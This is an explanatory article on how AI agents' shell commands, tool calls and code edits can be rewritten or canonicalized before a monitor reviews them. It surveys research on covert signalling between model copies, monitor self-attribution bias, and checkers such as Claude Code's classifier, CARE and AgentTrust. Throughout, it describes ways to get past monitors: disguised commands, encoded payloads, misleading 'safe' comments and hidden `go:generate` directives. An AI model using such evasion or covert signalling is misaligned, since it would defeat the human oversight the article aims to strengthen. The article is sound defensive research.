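# Rewriting what an AI monitor sees when an agent's actions must run verbatim

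## Why an agent's actions cannot be reworded like its answers

An AI agent is a language model connected to a computer system. Some of the text it produces is carried out there as actions, such as a shell command that deletes a file, a structured tool call that sends an email, or a file edit that changes a line of code. Agents make mistakes, and some researchers worry that a future agent might work against the people who run it. Developers therefore often add a monitor, which is a model or program that judges each action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

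The monitor is often a language model too, sometimes the same model as the agent. In that case the agent's choice of words might carry a covert signal, which is information placed in the wording or form of an output so that one reader notices it and others do not. One possible remedy is to show the monitor a reworded copy. This is fairly easy with ordinary prose but not with actions, because the computer executes the exact text.

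### From text to execution

Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, shows the agent loop in its simplest form. An application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with a block of JSON, a standard text format for structured data, that names a tool and gives its parameters. The application reads the parameters, carries out the operation on the file and sends the result back to the model, which then continues. The model never accesses the file directly. A monitor reviews the call before it runs, and the application holds the call until the monitor returns a verdict. The emitted call is the exact text of the action as the agent produced it.

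### What rewording is meant to remove

Two copies of a model share everything they learned in training, which might let them understand each other without prior agreement. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested this with a guessing game. One instance of a model received two words, one of which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate instance, with no access to the first one's context, had to name the target from the descriptions. The researchers played each of 300 word pairs twice, swapping the target, and counted a pair as a success only if both guesses were correct, so random guessing would score 25%. They told the writer to avoid any signal that a naive reader would notice, and scored a trial as a failure if a screening model found one.

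Under those conditions, six of the seven models scored between about 5% and 64%, with some of the low scores coming from models that used up their output limit while deliberating. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.67%. Models from different families did worse together than copies of one model, succeeding on 40% to 83% of 30 word pairs that all three models involved had already solved with their own copies. So using a monitor from another family lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. However, both sides knew they were playing, and Shirnin and Kudelya caution against treating the result as evidence about ordinary agents, which have no such instructions. The result shows that at least one frontier model has the capability, but not whether any deployed agent uses it.

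In work on monitoring untrusted models, researchers have proposed paraphrasing as a countermeasure to collusion. According to a comment on *Untrusted monitoring insights from watching ChatGPT play*, paraphrasing and redaction together are plausibly enough to make reliable collusion too hard for the models in question.

A monitor can also be lenient towards its own model without any signal. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and computer actions. The models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a fresh conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. Stating in the prompt that the same model had written the action had little effect. The obvious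 fix is therefore to change where the action appears, and rewording it may not help. However, the bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, so it may partly come from the model recognising its own text, and a paraphrase might reduce that part.

### A paraphrased answer can replace the original

When an agent's output is an answer to a question, a second model can paraphrase it for the monitor to read. If the monitor approves, the user receives the same paraphrase, so neither the monitor nor the user sees the original wording. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes the same substitution for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A separate model rewrites the reasoning, and the first model continues from the rewritten text.

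Paraphrasing can damage even prose. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reports experiments in which an aggressive paraphraser made summaries vaguer and dropped details such as high expenses and negative cash flow. Those details were reasons for rejection, so the model that read the summaries leaned towards acceptance. Paraphrasing also failed to remove signals carried by the meaning of a text. Still, an answer that has lost a detail remains an answer, and a human reader can often make up for clumsy wording, whereas a shell runs a command exactly as written.

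### Three actions

The first example is a short shell command with a quoted argument:

```
rm "old notes.txt"
```

Before the shell runs `rm "old notes.txt"`, it turns the line into an argument vector, the ordered list of arguments that a program receives. Here the list is `rm` and `old notes.txt`, and the command deletes one file. Without the quotation marks, the list becomes `rm`, `old` and `notes.txt`, and the command tries to delete two different files. Using a synonym also changes the command, because `rm "previous notes.txt"` names a file that probably does not exist. Single quotation marks would produce the same argument vector as double ones here, but the swap is not safe in general, because a typical Unix shell replaces `$NAME` with the value of a variable inside double quotes and leaves it alone inside single quotes. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the company's coding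 agent Claude Code asks the user before running a PowerShell command that writes `"It's done"` to a file, even in a mode that approves similar commands automatically, because it cannot validate an argument whose quoted and unquoted readings differ.

Next, a JSON call that sends an email:

```
{"name": "send_email",
 "input": {"to": "dana@example.com",
           "subject": "Invoice 4471",
           "body": "Please pay 1,250 euros by Friday."}}
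```

Someone could reorder the fields or add spaces between them, and a normal JSON parser would read the same call. But if they renamed `to` as `recipient`, a tool that expects `to` would probably reject the call. The body is easier to paraphrase because it is prose, but a paraphrase can change the request without causing an error. "Please settle the invoice this week" leaves out the amount and may change the deadline, yet the tool would still send the email and Dana would act on it. Even if the paraphrase were perfect, sending it would mean Dana read words the agent did not write.

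The last example comes from Anthropic's guide. A file called `primes.py` lacks a colon at the end of a line, and the agent calls an edit tool that replaces one string with another:

```
old string:  for num in range(2, limit + 1)
new string:  for num in range(2, limit + 1):
```

The old string must match the file exactly, including whitespace and indentation. If a paraphraser writes `limit+1` without the spaces, the tool finds no match because it compares characters, even though Python would treat the two versions alike. If the paraphraser shortens the old string to `limit`, the tool finds several matches and returns a request for more context. The tool reports both of these mistakes. But if the paraphraser leaves the old string alone and changes `num` to `n` in the new one, the edit succeeds. The program then crashes when it reaches the next lines of the file, which still refer to `num`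 even though it no longer has a value.

### What counts as the same action

Let *a* be the emitted call and *r(a)* the monitor's copy, the version that the monitor reads. An action's effect depends on its text and on the state of the computer, including which files exist, what value each variable has, and which directory the command runs in. Let *E(a, s)* be everything that changes, on the computer or beyond it, when *a* runs in state *s*. A rewrite is behaviour-preserving if *E(r(a), s) = E(a, s)*, meaning that both versions have the same effects when run in the same state.

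Whether two commands do the same thing can depend on the state in which they run. If `old notes.txt` is the only file in a directory whose name begins with "old", `rm old*` does the same thing as `rm "old notes.txt"`. In another directory, `rm old*` may delete a dozen files. A monitor that lacks the state may be unable to judge even the unaltered command. By default, Claude Code's monitor blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the conversation it sees does not assign the variable a value, because it cannot tell what the command would delete.

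An agent can also send a covert signal through its choice between texts that have the same effect, without compromising its task. For example, it can choose between single and double quotation marks, or between different orders of JSON fields. Fixed rules can convert such variants to a single standard form in the monitor's copy, so the monitor does not see which one the agent chose. The choice of which file to delete could in principle carry a signal too, but no rewrite that preserves behaviour can hide that choice. Variants can also evade simpler monitors. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* warns that a rule requiring a person's approval for commands that begin with `git push` does not catch a push written as `git -C <dir> push`.

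There are three ways to combine what the monitor judges with what the computer runs:

- Judge *a* and run *a*. The verdict concerns the very text that runs, so no rewriting error can come between them. Any covert signal in the wording reaches the monitor intact.
- Judge *r(a)* and run *a*. The monitor is spared whatever the rewrite removes, and the agent's command still works as written. But the monitor has judged a text that the computer never runs, and if the copy misdescribes the action, it may approve something harmful.
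- Judge *r(a)* and run *r(a)*. Monitor and computer share one text again, and the original wording reaches neither. If the rewrite does not preserve behaviour, the task fails or the computer does something the agent never asked for.

Verbatim execution means running *a* without rewording it. Delivering a paraphrased answer is like judging and running the reworded version, *r(a)*. This is tolerable for prose because small changes seldom ruin it.

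### Partial removal in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is a deployed system that hides some of the agent's wording from its monitor but leaves the agent's commands unchanged. The monitor is a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, and it handles most of the approvals a user would otherwise give by hand. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system strips out the agent's own messages, the outputs of its tools and the descriptions attached to its tool calls. The classifier reads the user's messages and the part of each call that will execute.

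The stated reason for dropping the agent's messages is that the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already given implicit approval. The concern is open persuasion rather than covert signals. The messages can be deleted instead of paraphrased because they have no effect on the computer. Removing the description makes the monitor's copy differ from the call the agent emitted, but the executable text stays as the agent wrote it.

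Anthropic compared this design with versions given other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results back in lowered performance on real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. The chosen design blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real oversteps. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, so rewording the command would not obviously have helped.

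The current documentation keeps the same division. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives user messages, tool calls other than read-only lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review instead, and the documentation does not list what that check reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now also receives information on whether a repository holds unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and whether a `git push` goes to a public or private destination.

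Unless one of the user's own rules decides the case first, this system sends both the `rm` command and the email to the classifier. The command arrives with its quotation marks in place, and the email presumably arrives with the prose the agent wrote in its body, because the body is part of what executes. The edit to `primes.py` never reaches the classifier if the file is in the working directory, where Claude Code approves ordinary edits automatically. The classifier also reads the messages that the agent sends to other agents and the final reports of helper agents that the agent starts, so the system is far from removing all agent-written prose.

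The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If that model is unavailable, Claude Code usually falls back on the session's own model, so the same model serves as agent and monitor, and the monitor sees the agent's commands verbatim. It is unknown whether this matters in practice. In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. This is good evidence that a monitor can judge unaltered commands, but the researchers had planted those commands, and no agent was trying to signal to the classifier.

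The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads prose by the agent that Claude Code's classifier does not see. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and it sees the exact approval request, user messages, tool outputs and the updates that the main agent has shown the user. Only the hidden reasoning is left out. In both products, the monitor sees the command as the agent wrote it.

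## Rewriting shell commands and tool calls for the monitor

Unlike Claude Code and Codex, several research systems from 2026 use fixed rules to rewrite each command before they check it. Their designers wanted to stop disguised dangerous commands from getting past a checker, not to remove covert signals. A checker that searches for particular strings can miss other spellings of the same command, as with `git push`. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a vulnerability in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93 that let attackers get past the check for read-only commands by abbreviating flags and using unusual spacing.

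Reducing every spelling to one standard text, the canonical form, could help with both problems. The checker then only has to recognise that text, and a monitor that sees only that text can't tell which spelling the agent chose.

### From emitted call to canonical form

Suppose the agent deletes the file from the earlier example, but does so through a second shell:

```
bash -c 'rm "old notes.txt"'
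```

This is a harmless way to write the command. `bash -c` starts a new shell and gives it the text in single quotes to run. A rewriter could reduce the command in five steps:

| Step | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove outer wrappers | `bash -c 'rm "old notes.txt"'` | `rm "old notes.txt"` |
| Normalize quoting | `rm "old notes.txt"` | `rm 'old notes.txt'` |
| Decode bounded encodings | `rm 'old notes.txt'` | the same text, since nothing in it is encoded |
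| Parse into a syntax tree | `rm 'old notes.txt'` | program: `rm`; one argument: `old notes.txt`; no pipes or redirections |
| Resolve paths | the tree and the working directory, `/home/sam/project` | `rm` with the argument `/home/sam/project/old notes.txt` |

To remove the wrapper, the rewriter strips exactly one layer of quoting, as the outer shell would. Even then, unwrapping can change what a command does, because the shell that the wrapper starts does not inherit variables that the first shell has not exported. A command that reads such a variable may behave differently outside the wrapper. The `rm` command reads no variables, so unwrapping it is safe.

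Next, the rewriter settles on one style of quotation mark, here single quotes, which leave this command's argument vector unchanged.

A command can also contain encoded text, such as characters given as numeric codes or a block of base64, which represents arbitrary data in letters, digits and a few symbols. The decoding step restores the plain text. Decoded text may contain another layer of encoding, so the rewriter needs a limit on how many layers it decodes. Otherwise a deeply nested command could take a long time to decode.

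The parser then turns the text into a syntax tree, which records the program, its arguments and any pipes or redirections. With the tree, a checker can tell that `rm` is the program in this command but only a search term in `grep rm log.txt`. The agent's choice of quotation marks no longer matters, because the tree holds the argument itself.

To resolve paths, the rewriter looks outside the command for the working directory, the user's home directory and the destinations of symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. It reads this information without changing anything. The resolved path can still mislead the monitor. If `old notes.txt` is a symbolic link, `rm` deletes only the link, but a rewritten copy that names the destination suggests that the destination will be deleted.

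None of these steps runs any part of the command, which limits what the rewriter can find out. In `rm "$(cat list.txt)"`, the shell first runs `cat list.txt` and uses the output as the name of the file to delete. The rewriter could get the name by running the inner command, but the monitor would not have approved that command yet, and an inner command can do anything an outer one can, including deleting files or sending data over the network. So the rewriter leaves the substitution in place, and the monitor's copy does not name the file.

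### CARE

CARE (Canonicalization, Attribution, and Resolution Engine) checks one Bash command at a time and covers all five steps. It receives the command and a few facts about the file system, but not the user's request or the conversation, so unlike Claude Code's classifier, it cannot account for whether the user asked for the action.

Liu and colleagues call the emitted command *c* and its rewritten form *N(c)*, which correspond to *a* and *r(a)*. *N* applies four kinds of rewrite in a fixed order, in a single pass. It unwraps shells, standardises quotes and escapes, decodes encoded text within limits, and undoes light disguises, such as splitting a command across several variables. The same input always gives the same output, and applying a rewrite a second time changes nothing. *N* also keeps the original tokens, the individual words and symbols of the command, beside the rewritten ones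 so that later layers can check both, which makes a faulty rewrite less likely to hide a danger. Any monitor that reads the full record can also still see how the agent spelled the command.

Four layers then give the command a score between 0 and 1 each:

- **Structure.** A parser called bashlex builds the syntax tree. An ordinary pipe between two programs scores 0.05, and a pipe that feeds text to a shell or another interpreter scores 1.00.
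- **Semantics.** A lexicon of about 250 programs assigns each one to a risk class. Reading a file scores 0, copying one locally 0.15, a network transfer 0.40 and a destructive command 1.00. A program that is not in the lexicon scores 0.35. Risky flags or targets add to the score.
- **Paths.** Reading from a system directory scores 0.10, while writing to it scores 0.70. Files in the agent's own workspace score 0, and files that hold secrets score at least 0.85 for reading and writing alike.
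- **Patterns.** CARE compares the command with 139 rules. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16.

A fifth layer computes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights of 0.3 each for semantics, paths and patterns, and 0.1 for structure. CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15, denies one with a total of 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as borderline.

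The rewriting leaves one worked example, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, unchanged. This command copies a folder to another machine. It scores 0.40 for semantics because it is a network transfer, 0.75 for patterns because it matches a rule about copying between machines, and 0 for structure and paths. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial.

For borderline commands, CARE first checks for strong evidence of danger, such as access to a file of secrets, and denies the command if it finds any. It sends the remaining commands to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with instructions to answer "dangerous" when in doubt. The model judged the `rsync` command safe, so the command ran. The model received the command verbatim, along with the total score and the names of any layers and rules that had fired. The rewriting therefore helps the fixed rules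 but doesn't protect the language model from a covert signal in the wording of a borderline command.

When bashlex cannot parse a command, CARE denies it if it contains a high-risk token and otherwise passes it to the other layers. CARE therefore fails closed only in part, since failing closed means refusing any action that the system cannot parse, rewrite or check. In one test, bashlex failed to parse 11% of 65 dangerous Bash commands. Liu and colleagues describe these as denied, yet they report a detection rate of 89% for the same set. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because CARE caught all of the commands after the researchers wrapped them for a different shell, where they all parsed.

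The main test used 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous and 329 safe. CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked three of the safe ones (0.91%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, was 85.64%. CARE took an average of 2.32 milliseconds per command. When CARE's language model judged every command by itself, F1 was 73.09% and 11.25% of the safe commands were wrongly blocked. Within CARE, the model judged only 23 commands and changed the outcome for three, all harmless `rsync` transfers, which is too few to rule out chance.

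Even a false-positive rate below 1% can mean blocking more harmless commands than dangerous ones when dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 out of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them and also block about 90 harmless commands.

Liu and colleagues also tested one model as both agent and monitor. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands from descriptions of attacks, and the researchers ran them in an isolated environment. Without a guard, 74.83% of the commands ran successfully. With the fixed rules alone, which block every borderline command, 37.33% passed the guard and succeeded. Adding the language model raised this to 52.50%. The researchers suggest that the model was too lenient because it had written the commands. This is plausible but unproven, since they did not try a judge from another family. The model in CARE can only relax the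 decisions of the fixed rules, so any judge that approves some borderline commands can raise the attacks' success rate.

When CARE allows a command, the shell runs the call the agent emitted, not the rewritten form. This helps to explain why CARE had so little effect on how many tasks an agent completed. The agent completed 57.00% of 300 harmless tasks with CARE and 57.33% without it, and CARE denied only one command. With up to five turns per task, the agent completed 65.33% either way. A mistake in the rewriting could have led to a wrong verdict, but it could not have broken a command that CARE allowed. These results therefore don't test whether *N(c)* would work if the computer ran it in place of *c*.

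They also leave open how much the rewriting helps with detection. The main ablation study, which removes one part of the system at a time, has no version without *N*. Leaving out the semantic layer lowers F1 by 26.68 percentage points, the path layer by 16.95, the patterns by 9.50 and the syntax tree by 1.79. The appendix omits the list of rewrite rules promised in the main text. It does break down the results for 250 disguised commands, of which the fixed rules caught 98% of those disguised with wrappers and 84% of those disguised with encodings, but the rewriting was switched on throughout, so these results don't show how much it contributed.

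In that test, the language model alone caught 98.4% of the disguised commands without any rewriting, compared with 90.8% for the full version of CARE. It also wrongly blocked 25.20% of the safe commands, compared with 11.60% for CARE. Disguise may be mainly a problem for rules that match text. A capable language model can often recognize disguised commands, so rewriting its copy needs another justification, such as removing covert signals.

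### Rewriting without a syntax tree

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which describes a checker for several kinds of agent action, provides better evidence on the value of rewriting. Its ShellNormalizer applies nine rewrites to the text of a command. Some fill in variables and aliases that the command itself defines. Others decode numeric character codes, join fragments of a word split by quotation marks, or work out the output of `echo` and `printf` when their arguments are fixed text. The normalizer never runs anything, so it leaves all other substitutions unchanged.

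The normalizer returns a set of variants rather than one canonical form. AgentTrust applies its rules to the original and to every variant, then keeps the most severe result, so a rewrite can raise the risk rating but never lower it.

Yang gives two reasons for not using a syntax tree. A full parser would have to handle many rare features of the shell language, which is a real difficulty. Developers might also be tempted to run substitutions to cover more cases, but they can choose not to, since CARE parses commands without running them.

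Yang measured the effect of the normalizer by switching it off. On a set of 630 scenarios containing 344 dangerous actions, the share of those actions that AgentTrust failed to block rose from 6.4% (about 22) to 15.7% (about 54). On another set of 300 scenarios, which contains few disguised commands, switching it off made no difference. The normalizer added almost nothing to the running time.

So the benefit depends on how often commands are disguised, and about 95 of the 630 scenarios were designed to test that. Yang also added rules to AgentTrust after seeing which scenarios it missed, so the miss rates are probably lower than they would be on new commands. This should matter less for the comparison between the two versions, because both used the same rules. The normalizer also has known gaps, including four cases from the smaller set where it decoded only the outer layer of a nested encoding.

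AgentTrust can also pass ambiguous actions to a language model, which again does not receive the rewritten text. The model's prompt contains the action's raw content and a plain-language description. If the agent supplies that description, the prompt includes the kind of text that Claude Code removes from its classifier's input.

*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats disguise itself as a warning sign. ClawGuard protects agents against malicious instructions hidden in web pages, tools and skill files, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Its normalizer first looks for signs of disguise, including encoded characters, nested commands, unusual separators and words broken up by quotation marks or backslashes. It then removes quotation marks and some backslashes, fills in simple variables and passes the result to a set of rules. The number and kind of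 signs determine an obfuscation level. If the level is medium or high, ClawGuard asks the user to approve the command and blocks it if the user refuses or does not answer in time.

This approach does not depend on decoding the command correctly, which is useful when the disguise is new, but the rewriting is crude. Taken literally, the rule about quotation marks turns `rm "old notes.txt"` into `rm old notes.txt`, so the rules are then applied to two file names instead of the one in the original command. This may not matter much for spotting a forbidden program, but it could matter for checking paths. Some of the warning signs, such as one command nested inside another, are also common in harmless scripts.

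Zhao and colleagues do not test the normalizer separately. They report that the full ClawGuard framework preserved 87.4% of an agent's normal task success when they rejected every request for approval, and 95.1% when they allowed up to three approvals per task. The framework also restricts which files, tools and websites the agent may use for each task, so it is unclear how many of the requests came from the normalizer.

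One component of ClawGuard does alter what runs. Before a tool call is checked, it replaces passwords, access keys and similar secrets with placeholders, and the tool receives the placeholders. This keeps the secrets from leaking, but a call that needs a key will fail until the user supplies it.

### Canonical JSON for structured calls

Structured tool calls are easier to standardise than shell commands, because JSON has a small grammar and a parser can read all of it without running anything. The usual rules are those of the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published in 2020 as RFC 8785. Its purpose is to let different programs compute the same hash, a short fingerprint of some data, even if they write the data differently. The rules cover four things:

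- **Key order.** The scheme sorts the keys of each object by the numeric codes of their characters, and does the same for objects inside other objects. Lists keep their order, because the order of a list can carry meaning.
- **Spacing.** There is no whitespace between the elements.
- **Numbers.** Each value has a single spelling, the one that JavaScript uses. `1250`, `1250.00` and `1.25e3` all become `1250`.
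- **Strings.** JSON allows a letter to appear either as itself or as a numeric code. The scheme always uses the letter itself. Only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters need an escape, and each has one fixed form.

Applied to the email from the earlier example, the scheme produces a single line:

```
{"input":{"body":"Please pay 1,250 euros by Friday.","subject":"Invoice 4471","to":"dana@example.com"},"name":"send_email"}
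```

The agent could have ordered the two outer keys and three inner keys in twelve ways, all of which become this text. The invoice number and amount are unchanged because they are parts of strings.

The scheme treats every number as a double-precision value, the standard format for decimals on most computers. This format cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion, so the scheme would turn 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992. If the original number identified an account and the tool read whole numbers exactly, the monitor would see a different account from the one the tool used. Developers can avoid this by sending long identifiers as strings.

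Duplicate keys are more dangerous. Suppose a call contains `to` twice, with two different addresses. The JSON standard advises against this but does not forbid it. Many parsers keep the last value, some keep the first and others report an error. If the rewriter keeps one address and the email tool keeps the other, the monitor approves a message to Dana while the tool sends it to someone else. The canonical form would look normal because parsing would already have removed the extra key. RFC 8785 therefore accepts only input without duplicate keys. The rewriter has to check for duplicates while it parses and refuse the call if it finds any. Some widely used parsers, including Python's built-in one, silently keep the last value unless the developer adds a check.

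Canonical JSON standardises the notation and leaves the content unchanged. Omitting an optional field may have the same effect as writing its default value, but the scheme does not convert one form to the other, so an agent could still choose between them. It does not merge characters that look alike but have different codes, so a misleading email address stays misleading. It also keeps the body of the email word for word, so any signal an agent hides in the phrasing of a payment request still reaches the monitor.

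### Descriptions written by a model

Fixed rules cannot reword prose, and even a canonical command still looks like code. Another option is to have a language model explain in ordinary language what the action does, and give the monitor that explanation. In *RACONTEUR*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early system that writes such explanations for security analysts, who have to decide whether a suspicious command is part of an attack. They fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model, on explanations of harmless and malicious commands. The system can also look up documentation for unfamiliar programs.

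RACONTEUR explains a command in three parts. It quotes each fragment and describes what that fragment does, then summarises the command's overall effect, and finally identifies the attacker's likely goal and method using MITRE ATT&CK categories.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo could sort commands into malicious and harmless using only the explanations. With RACONTEUR's explanations, it identified 79.2% of the malicious commands, and 83.7% of the commands it labeled malicious were malicious. With GPT-4's explanations, it identified only 59.8% of the malicious commands. The comparison does not include a model that saw the commands themselves, so it is unclear how much information the explanations lost. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

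Part of the loss comes from omission. Deng and colleagues compared the general-purpose models' explanations with reference explanations and found less overlap in wording for malicious commands than for harmless ones. They infer that the models left out necessary information about the malicious commands. Overlap in wording is a rough measure, since a good explanation can use different words, but the pattern is worrying because details matter most for malicious commands.

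Even a correct summary can leave out details the monitor needs. In one of RACONTEUR's examples, a command connects to a network address and gives whoever is there control of the computer, but the summary refers only to "a remote host". A monitor would need the address to tell the company's own server from a stranger's. Summarizing `rm "old notes.txt"` as "deletes a text file" is accurate, but the monitor can't use it to check that the agent chose the right file. An explanation drawn from the command and its documentation also can't show whether that file is the only copy.

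An explanation can also contain too much, such as a judgement about the action. RACONTEUR's summary of the network command adds that someone could use it for malicious purposes. A monitor that relies on such remarks is partly repeating the explainer's judgement.

The piece-by-piece part of the explanation is the least useful against covert signals because it quotes the command, which passes the agent's spelling on to the monitor. The summary removes most of the wording, but the model that writes it has to read the emitted call. If that model is a copy of the agent, it might pick up a signal and pass it on, or describe the action more favorably than it deserves. Using a different model would reduce this risk. Developers could also limit the effect of the summary's omissions by pairing it with the canonical argument vector. The monitor would then get the exact program, file and address from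 fixed rules, and use the summary only to help interpret them.

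## Rewriting file edits and code for the monitor

A file edit usually contains more free wording than a shell command. Most comments and variable names don't affect how a program runs, so an agent can write almost anything in them. A rewriter can strip or standardise this text in the monitor's copy, but some of it does change how the program runs, and some of it helps the monitor understand the code.

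Suppose an agent has written a Python function that deletes old files from a cache. It now adds the line that begins with `requests.post`, which sends the number of deleted files to a server:

```python
def clean_cache(folder, max_age=30):
    # Delete old files so the disk doesn't fill up
    limit = time.time() - max_age*86400
    removed = 0
    for entry in os.scandir(folder):
        if entry.is_file() and entry.stat().st_mtime < limit:
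            os.remove(entry.path)  # safe, the cache can be rebuilt
            removed += 1
    requests.post('https://stats.example.net/cache', json={"removed": removed})
    return removed
```

### How much of the file to show

The emitted call contains only an old string, `return removed`, and a new string with the extra line in front of it. A rewriter can present this as a diff, which marks added lines with a plus sign:

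```
+    requests.post('https://stats.example.net/cache', json={"removed": removed})
     return removed
```

This leaves the agent's wording unchanged, but the monitor can't tell whether `removed` is a number or a list of file names, and sending file names to an outside server would be worse. The whole function shows that `removed` is a count that starts at zero and goes up by one with each deletion. To show the monitor the whole function, the rewriter has to apply the edit to a current copy of the file.

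Showing more of the file does not always help. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave eight models 350 pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. With the diff and a short summary, the models found between 15% and 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt also included material from the surrounding code. Kumar attributes this to diluted attention, but even the longest prompts had only about 2,500 tokens, which is very short for these models. How Kumar selected the extra material may matter more. In about two thirds of the pull requests, the problem was visible in the changed lines, so extra context could not have helped much there.

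Other results suggest that the relevance of the context matters more than the amount. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), models found more of the important bugs when given the code linked to a change by data flow than when given only the diff or the surrounding function. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic search retrieved irrelevant code, and the model reliably caught only errors visible in the diff, such as misspellings. For the cache function, a good copy might therefore contain the diff and the two lines that set `removed`.

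Large edits are a separate problem. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic code changes and 0.066 on real pull requests. The real diffs were about 20 times larger, but they also contained formatting noise and multi-file changes, so size may not explain the whole drop. Models did best on diffs of 10 to 50 lines. Splitting a large edit would probably help, although an agent could then spread a harmful change across several parts.

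### Stripping comments

With its comments removed, the function has nine lines:

```python
def clean_cache(folder, max_age=30):
    limit = time.time() - max_age*86400
    removed = 0
    for entry in os.scandir(folder):
        if entry.is_file() and entry.stat().st_mtime < limit:
            os.remove(entry.path)
            removed += 1
    requests.post('https://stats.example.net/cache', json={"removed": removed})
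    return removed
```

The rewriter needs a parser for this, because a `#` can also appear inside a string, for example in a web address.

One of the comments claimed that the deletion was safe, which the monitor cannot check from the function. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much claims like this affect a language model's judgement. For 200 programming problems in each of five languages, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution, removed all comments, and asked models whether each solution was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 84.8% of the incorrect Java solutions without comments and 65.5% with the comment "correct code" at the top. GPT-4o's rate fell from 63.3% to 51.0%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

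However, some comments have effects because tools act on them:

| Comment | Effect |
|---|---|
| `//go:build linux` | Go includes the file only when it builds the program for Linux |
| `//go:generate ./setup.sh` | The `go generate` tool runs `./setup.sh` |
| `# coding=latin-1` | Python uses this encoding to turn the file's bytes into characters |
| `# type: ignore` | A type checker reports no errors for that line |

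Stripping a `//go:generate` comment is especially dangerous. Golang Weekly's *The Magic of Go Comments* explains that `go generate` scans source files for these comments and runs the commands it finds. If an agent's edit adds only such a comment and the rewriter strips it, the monitor sees an edit that changes nothing, but the command still runs the next time someone uses `go generate`.

A `# type: ignore` comment doesn't change how the program runs, but it can hide a mistake from the developers. At the top of a file, it makes the type checker mypy ignore every error in that file. A rewrite for the monitor should therefore include any edit that switches off a check.

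The rewriter could keep comments that match a list of known directives, but spacing and position also matter. Go Wiki's *Comments* states that `go:` directives have no space after `//`, so a rewriter that added one would make a working directive look like an ordinary comment. Python's *PEP 263* requires an encoding declaration to be on the first or second line, and Wilk (2015), in *please document that no code preceding encoding declaration is allowed*, points out that Python ignores a declaration on the second line if there is code on the first.

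Two tools can also read the same file differently. In Python-Dev's *What does a double coding cookie mean?* (2016), Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, describes a file with two encoding declarations, where Python used the first and mypy used the second. If a rewriter made mypy's mistake, the monitor could see different characters from the ones Python runs. It would be safer for the rewriter to reject files with conflicting declarations. It could also leave a marker wherever it removes an ordinary comment, so that no edit looks empty.

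The evidence on what a monitor loses without ordinary comments is mixed. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that two of three models detected more vulnerable functions when the researchers stripped comments and preprocessor directives, though the comparison doesn't show whether false alarms also rose. But *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments made models up to three times as accurate at fixing bugs when both the training data and the code to be fixed contained them. Nobody wrote those comments to mislead the model, whereas an agent might write comments to mislead a monitor.

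*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) suggests that a reviewer first judge the security of a code change without its description, then use the description to check whether the code does what its author intended. The researchers did not test this procedure. It could also be used for code comments.

### Renaming variables

Next, the rewriter replaces the names of local variables with short placeholders, numbered in order of appearance:

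```python
def clean_cache(folder, max_age=30):
    v1 = time.time() - max_age*86400
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in os.scandir(folder):
        if v3.is_file() and v3.stat().st_mtime < v1:
            os.remove(v3.path)
            v2 += 1
    requests.post('https://stats.example.net/cache', json={"removed": v2})
    return v2
```

The names `limit`, `removed` and `entry` are safe to replace because nothing outside the function uses them. But `max_age` is part of the function's public interface, and another file may call `clean_cache("tmp", max_age=7)`. Renaming it only in this function would make it hard for the monitor to connect that call to the function. Names such as `os.remove` belong to a library and identify the operation, so they have to stay.

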